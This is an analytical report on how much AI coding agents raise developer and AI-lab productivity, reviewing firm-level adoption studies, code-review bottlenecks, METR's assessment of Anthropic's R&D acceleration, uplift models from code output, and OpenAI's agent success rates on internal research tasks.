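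The estimate is right only if both firms would have followed the same path without AI, an assumption called parallel trends. The assumption fails if, for example, firms buy agents just as they start a big project. Researchers check that the groups followed similar trends before adoption, but this can't detect a change that begins in the month the agents arrive. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of hiring, has a stronger basis for comparison because it uses the dates of firms' contract reviews. The schedules for these reviews were set before GitHub's coding assistant Copilot existed, so the timing is unlikely to reflect a firm's plans.

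The method also needs people who have not adopted AI, and they are becoming scarce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where tool logs showed AI use by 451 of 564 developers. Of the other 113 developers, 36 had submitted at least one change that the company labelled as AI-written. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that 16–23% of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents when the tools were only a few months old.

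Using earlier adopters as the comparison can give badly wrong answers. Suppose firm A adopts agents in the first year and firm B adopts them in the second. In the second year, B grows by 20%, while A's agents improve and it grows by another 25%. Comparing B with A would suggest that agents reduced B's output by 4%. Newer statistical methods avoid this by comparing each adopter only with firms that have not adopted yet, but no such firms remain once everyone has adopted. A new model also reaches most users at about the same time. These designs are therefore better at measuring the effect of adopting agents than the growth in uplift afterwards.

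### More code, little more finished work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. In a post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton date a firm's adoption of AI assistants from its first business licence for Copilot or Cursor.

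| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (not significant) | 30% more |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more (not significant) | 23% more |
| Completed tasks and projects | no significant change | no significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out |

The last row counts "issues", which are tasks that close once the code is in use, and "epics", which are whole projects or features. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take and found no change in the average predicted time, which suggests that issues have not become larger. Their estimates are for whole firms, including engineers who rarely use the tools, so the effect on regular users is probably larger.

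Finished work per engineer could also rise if firms did the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in engineering employment, but they couldn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. If finished work rose by 12% while the number of engineers fell by 13.8%, finished work per engineer would rise by 30%. Both figures are the largest changes consistent with the data, so the true change is probably much smaller.

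Because non-adopters are scarce, Demirer and colleagues match each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active on GitHub a year earlier. Many developers in 2024 already used autocomplete or chatbots, so the estimates for 2025 measure what agents added to those older tools, along with the effects of anything else that changed between the two years.

The next table shows the effects five to seven months after adoption. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request.

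| Outcome | Autocomplete, 2022 | Interactive agents, 2025 | Autonomous agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% more | 741% more | 658% more |
| Files changed | 51% more | 187% more | 52% more |
| Commits | 36% more | 109% more | 34% more |
| Pull requests | 11% more | 65% more | 72% more |
| Projects worked on | 14% more | 26% more | 14% more |
| Releases | 10% more | 20% more | not measured |

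The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are the sums of each row. They combine estimates for different groups of developers, so they don't describe any one developer's progress through all three kinds of tool. The estimates also average percentage changes, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Among the most active quarter of developers, interactive agents raised commits by 62%, compared with 109% overall.

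Some of the increase may come from developers trying new tools when they are already busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker itself may make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as an upper bound on this bias. The study covers only public projects, misses most software that companies build for their own use, and has only indirect evidence of quality.

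App stores show how much of the extra software people use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents became widespread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps still received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to find and use them.

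### Do newer tools have larger effects?

The closest these data come to a time trend is the comparison of autocomplete with agents in the same study. Demirer and colleagues estimate that total commits were 1.36 times the level without AI in 2022 and 2.8 times in 2025, while releases went from 1.10 to 1.3 times. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon would have doubled 5.6 times in those three years, so these multiples grew about 1.14x per doubling for commits and 1.03x for releases. The figure for commits is close to the 1.17x from METR's two trials, although those trials measured time rather than output.

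The people who adopted the tools also changed. Autocomplete adopters made about 18 commits a week before adoption, compared with 6 for agent adopters, and less active developers tend to gain more in percentage terms. But even among the most active quarter of each group, who made similar numbers of commits, autocomplete raised commits by 21% and interactive agents by 62%.

The growth in releases is less certain. The difference between 10% and 20% has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 20 percentage points, if the two samples are independent. The estimated growth also varies widely by tool. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, while the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and Codex were close to zero.

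Newer models may also increase the effect of a tool that people already use. Demirer and colleagues followed the earliest Claude Code adopters and found that the tool's effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The effect of autocomplete did not rise this way in 2022, when its underlying model stayed the same. They conclude that the growth came more from better models than from users' practice. But their chart ends in December, about a month after the release, and it shows commits, not finished software.

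He et al. followed developers for longer, but at a single firm. Their study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm sells customer-support software and doesn't limit how much its engineers can spend on AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09x increase. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers' idle months, rose 2.31x. Both increases reflect everything that changed at the company, not only AI. By comparing developers within the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46x gain to AI at the level of use in April 2026. If AI had no effect on these developers in early 2025, that gain works out to about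 1.11x for each of the 3.6 doublings in the horizon since then.

The 1.46x estimate depends on the statistical method. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted, put the average effect since adoption at 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither result clearly rules out zero effect. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low because the methods treat the steep rise in early 2026 as a calendar effect rather than an effect of AI. So few non-adopters remain that either explanation is possible.

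The results from He and colleagues also conflict with the view that better models explain most of the growth. Output rose as each developer gained experience with the tools, from 1.5x after three months to 2x after nine. When they tried to isolate the effects of new models, they estimated that output fell 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a further 19% with Opus 4.5, then rose 85% with Opus 4.6. The same method showed a 21% fall for a fake release date in August 2025, so it was measuring something other than the models. Spending on Claude Code also rose twentyfold per developer in nine months. Developers may have used it more because the models had improved, and one firm's records aren't enough to separate the effect of heavier use from that of better models.

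### Why code increases more than releases

Each step from code to release includes work that AI speeds up less, so the bottleneck formula predicts that the gain will shrink. Demirer and colleagues use a related model, which combines the output of one stage with the human work needed at the next. If a stage's output grows by a factor of *A* and human work stays the same, their best-fitting values give:

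growth at the next stage = (0.75 × *A*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

However large *A* becomes, the next stage can grow by at most 1.59x. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code to releases, shows that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete, with 3.3 times as much code as before, already gives almost the same rise. Releases rose 20% with interactive agents, which suggests that these agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and fitted it to only six autocomplete estimates.

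Part of the shrinkage may come from how the studies count output. With interactive agents, lines of code rose 8.4-fold and releases 1.2-fold, so each release contained about seven times as many changed lines. A team that releases every Friday will not release more often when it writes more code, though each release may contain more improvements. But many of the changed lines add little. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more.

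Code review is the best-documented bottleneck. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, agents increased the amount of code to check. Reviews also took longer after agents arrived, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

The company in He and colleagues' study dealt with the same problem by having people review a smaller share of the changes. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests with no human review therefore rose about ninefold.

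Careful review grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests. The share of pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total grew, the number with such comments still rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The rest of the extra human review was approvals without comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than similar ones by the same developer.

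Review does not slow AI-written code everywhere. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in open-source projects merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Codex's pull requests merged fastest, possibly because people gave it simpler and better-defined tasks.

### Do firms need more time?

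Firms may need longer to reorganize around AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that industrial AI in American manufacturing reduced productivity at first and brought gains later. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says that firms still develop software with workflows designed before AI. He suggests smaller teams and more people working on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

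The timing of the studies makes this plausible. In the study by He and colleagues, the gain doubled between three and nine months of use, from 1.5x to 2x. The estimates by Demirer and colleagues stop at 30 weeks, and few of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study can have had agents for much more than a year by March 2026. These last two studies could have missed gains that take longer to appear.

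But the later gains that He and colleagues found were in pull requests, which had already risen in the other two studies. They had no records of completed tasks or releases, so they can't show that more time helps finished software catch up. The company adjusted partly by accepting more code without human review. Developers did not reverse earlier changes more often or spend disproportionate effort fixing AI-written code, but these measures can miss defects that take months to cause trouble. The gain was 44% in newer projects but only 12% (not significant) in projects from before 2022. Established firms can't quickly replace their old code, so reorganizing may help them less than it helps new companies.

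Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed work after firms adopted assistants such as Copilot, even though these have been available since 2022. But assistants increased code output much less than agents did, so there was less extra code that could have led to more completed work.

If firms always took a year to turn better tools into more finished software, output would start to rise a year late but then grow as fast as it would have without the delay, whereas a lasting bottleneck would keep output growing more slowly than the amount of code. Two more years of data on the firms that adopted agents in 2025 could distinguish a delay from a bottleneck, but by then few firms without agents may be left for comparison.

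## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

AI companies get the newest models first and keep detailed records of how their staff use them. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and inferred that uplift from AI was probably the main cause. In polls that METR reviewed, staff with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Neither figure comes from a comparison with people working without AI.

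### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the newsletter thezvi, their evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code and pull requests, and about 15 interviews.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

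The estimate depends on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it adds unreleased models, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices of method give 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gives 1.4x. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated its models, which would make their later growth look too fast, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

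The index also covers only work that a program or language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks. In METR's tests that month, models were much weaker at work that calls for judgement.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It reached this estimate largely by ruling out other causes. Faster progress usually comes from more computing power, but METR is confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, and staff said that AI mostly assisted researchers instead of doing research alone. METR thinks other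 causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown during the year.

Nobody could observe Anthropic doing the same research without AI, so the 80% figure is only as reliable as METR's list of other causes. METR says the company might have had a run of good ideas, or its progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. METR also says it may equally have underestimated the acceleration.

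Outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and forecasts of how future models would score. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

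METR's conclusion is still better evidence than a company's claim about itself, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. The result also went against expectations. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

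To get from faster progress to uplift, one needs to know how much progress depends on researchers and how much on computing power. Kwa cites a rough rule from Greenblatt:

R&D speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9x, then AI alone gives a speed-up of 1.72x. With no change in compute, this speed-up requires a researcher uplift of 1.72^(1/0.55), or 2.7x. The next table shows the results for other values.

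| Acceleration of benchmark progress | Part due to AI, at 80% of the increase | Researcher uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (with all developers' models) | 1.32x | 1.7x |
| 1.5x (lower end of METR's interval) | 1.40x | 1.8x |
| 1.9x (METR's estimate) | 1.72x | 2.7x |
| 2.8x (upper end of METR's interval) | 2.44x | 5.1x |

These uplift figures can't show whether uplift keeps pace with benchmarks, because they are calculated from benchmark scores. If Anthropic's scores had risen faster only because it trained its models on tasks more like the benchmarks, the same calculation would still show higher uplift. An independent check would have to measure what researchers get done.

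### Can staff be 12 times as productive if the company is only twice as fast?

The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. It is about double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup is not the same as a speedup of the whole company.

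In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff had reported a 4x uplift. The increase to 12x over seven months is threefold, while a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 3.4-fold over the same period. Taken at face value, uplift at Anthropic has almost kept pace with the horizon. No trial or output record shows uplift growing nearly that fast. But the survey and the polls used different methods, and people with access to the strongest internal model are probably among the heaviest users of AI.

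In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a different staff survey in its February risk report, citing the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. A quick poll is unlikely to do better. The choice of average also matters, because a few very high estimates can raise the mean well above the median. In results from another Anthropic system card, quoted in a LessWrong post by wunan, the uplift reported by heavy users had a median of 2x but a mean of more than 3x.

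It is also unclear what respondents mean by 12x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the earlier 4x, in its most literal sense, to mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post calls a 4x gain in this sense very unlikely. At 12x, a researcher would do a year's work in a month, and probably few people in a Slack poll meant that.

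They may have been thinking of the tasks they do with AI. Suppose those tasks would make up three quarters of a researcher's time without AI, and the rest goes no faster. The bottleneck formula gives the researcher's total speed-up, and Greenblatt's rule converts it into the company's:

researcher: 1 / (0.25 + 0.75 / 12) = 3.2x

company: 3.2^0.55 = 1.9x

Both reported figures in this example are right. The three-quarters share is invented and happens to give METR's estimate. If the share were half, the researcher's speed-up would be 1.8x and the company's 1.4x. If the 12x applied to everything researchers do, the rule would give 3.9x for the company, above the top of METR's range.

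The two figures also cover different periods. Staff described their work in October with a model that had just become available, but the 1.9x is an average over a year in which they mostly used weaker models. Research takes months to produce a better model, so any benefit from using the newest model would hardly show in the benchmark scores yet.

Some of the reported speedup may also add little value, as METR expects. In a 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, reported in HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*, 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

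### What eight times as much code implies

Code is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In his July note, Kwa works out what this would mean for a researcher's total output. He uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, with *β* for the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI:

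research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

If developers spent half their time coding and AI does not help with their other work, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x. Kwa asked people what share of time they found reasonable, and the median answer was roughly half. A share of one third would lower the uplift to 2x, and a quarter would lower it to 1.7x.

It is much less sensitive to how far code can take the place of other work. In a more general version of the formula, a parameter *σ* measures this substitutability. With *g* for how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, *M* for the increase in code and *U* for the researcher's uplift:

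*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1 / (*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1)

When *σ* is 0.5, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so as researchers become able to code faster, the share of their time spent coding falls from 50% to 17%. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, they must code 23 times faster. This frees enough time for other work that the uplift is still 2.75x. When *σ* is 2, code can replace much of the other work, and coding rises to 83% of their time. They need to code only 4.8 times faster to produce the same amount, and the uplift is 2.91x.

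An eightfold rise in code can come from a huge speed-up on work of limited use or a modest speed-up on widely useful work. The difference in speed-up is nearly offset by the difference in usefulness. If extra code were both easy to write and very valuable, researchers would have written more than eight times as much.

The cancellation is partly luck, because it is closest when the amount of code has risen by a factor of *e*² (about 7.4) and weakens when the increase is larger or smaller. The next table shows the results of Kwa's equations for the three quarters for which he gives Anthropic's figures, and for a hypothetical later quarter.

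| Period | Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | Uplift with Cobb-Douglas | Range for *σ* from 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 2.3x to 2.5x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 2.7x to 2.9x |
| Imaginary later quarter | 20x | 4.5x | 3.4x to 6.0x |

Uplift grows 1.8-fold from the first row to the third, over about six months. If the time horizon doubled every four months, uplift grew about 1.47x per doubling, well above the 1.17x from METR's two developer trials. The 1.8-fold growth would be an overestimate if the share of barely useful code was rising.

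Adjusting for wordier code could lower the uplift estimate to about 2x. Kwa reexamined METR's first trial, using the ten developers who had finished tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves 4.4x as much code and an uplift of 2.1x.

Kwa also tried a model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as code for large experiments. If low-stakes code took up half of coding time before AI, the eightfold rise would mean that people write low-stakes code 23 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. This model gives a total uplift of 2.33x to 2.66x, or 1.84x to 2.08x after the correction for length.

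The estimate could be lower still if some of the merged code is barely useful. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 27% of Claude-assisted work was work that nobody would otherwise have done. If the same share of its merged code were worthless, useful code would have grown 5.8-fold and the uplift would be 2.4x, or 1.8x after also correcting for length. Treating all the additional work as worthless is probably too harsh, though the share may have grown since 2025.

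Kwa thinks all these effects together are unlikely to bring uplift below 2x, and his central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone. He points out that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output stood at 2.5 times the old level, so the wordiness of AI-written code explains little of the later rise to eightfold. AI may also speed up other work, and a 1.3x speedup there would raise the 2.83x to 3.2x. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

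The inference is more useful than the staff polls because it starts from something Anthropic counted. Its weakest point is the assumption that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. METR's first trial gives a reason to doubt this, since developers there kept choosing tools that slowed them down.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents succeed at tasks from its own research. Its September report covered the year to August, and a November update extended the series to October. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

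The tasks come from researchers' ordinary use of coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI used a framework from Epoch to sort this activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Agents did more implementation and experimental work as the year went on, but researchers still rarely used them for high-level planning.

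The Rundown AI notes that the September success charts leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents attempted 100 tasks and 28 succeeded, 52 failed and 20 were unclear, the charts would show a success rate of 35%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 48%. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed human intervention.

Even so, the figures suggest that agents are improving on real research nearly as fast as on benchmarks. If we fit METR's success curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale), the 50% time horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The estimate is rough because each curve is fitted to only two points. By this estimate, the time horizon of OpenAI's agents is far shorter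 than in the public results but is growing only slightly more slowly.

A success rate doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't include the time researchers spend on the task or how long they would have taken alone. If delegating takes 25% of a task's normal time and researchers redo every failure by hand, as assumed earlier, the speed-up on two-to-four-hour tasks would have risen from 0.98x (a slight slowdown) in March to 1.27x in October, while the success rate doubled. On the longer tasks, the speed-up would have risen from 0.89x to 1.11x, before counting the help that many successful runs needed.

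Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to agents. If they hand over harder tasks as they trust the agents more, the success rate could stay level while uplift rises. If they learn which tasks suit an agent, the success rate could rise even if the models don't improve.

OpenAI also has some evidence on output. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But researchers also had more computing power, and OpenAI had no comparison group working without agents.

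In September, Naam read OpenAI's data differently and concluded that success on its real research tasks had been flat up to July. The October figures don't contradict him about those months, but the series is no longer flat. If success on the longer tasks had not improved by July, the whole rise from 13% to 35% came in the next three months. A new model or a change in the tasks researchers delegated could produce such a jump.

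### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace of progress?

For most of 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. In April, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview called the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI, and placed it mainly in engineering work, with less in research judgement. Anthropic's public risk report in August still put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated it at 1.5x or more, but Anthropic did not declare a doubling.

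These statements deserve some weight because Anthropic had data that outsiders couldn't see. But METR found that the August report understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The private version's central estimate was just under 2x, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97x. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a total above 2x plausible.

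METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may already have crossed the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic changed its position on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company says it has met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Anthropic has withdrawn its general denial without reporting that its current models have caused a doubling.

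Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. METR's 1.9x is the rate of recent progress relative to the average rate before October 2025. Anthropic's policy also requires a harder comparison, with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has passed this harder test. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

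The policy also separates the pace of progress from the productivity of researchers. Under Greenblatt's rule, Anthropic's pace of progress would double only once researcher uplift reached about 3.5x. Kwa's estimate of 2.83x uplift would speed up progress by 1.77x, so it could be right even though Anthropic reported less than a doubling.
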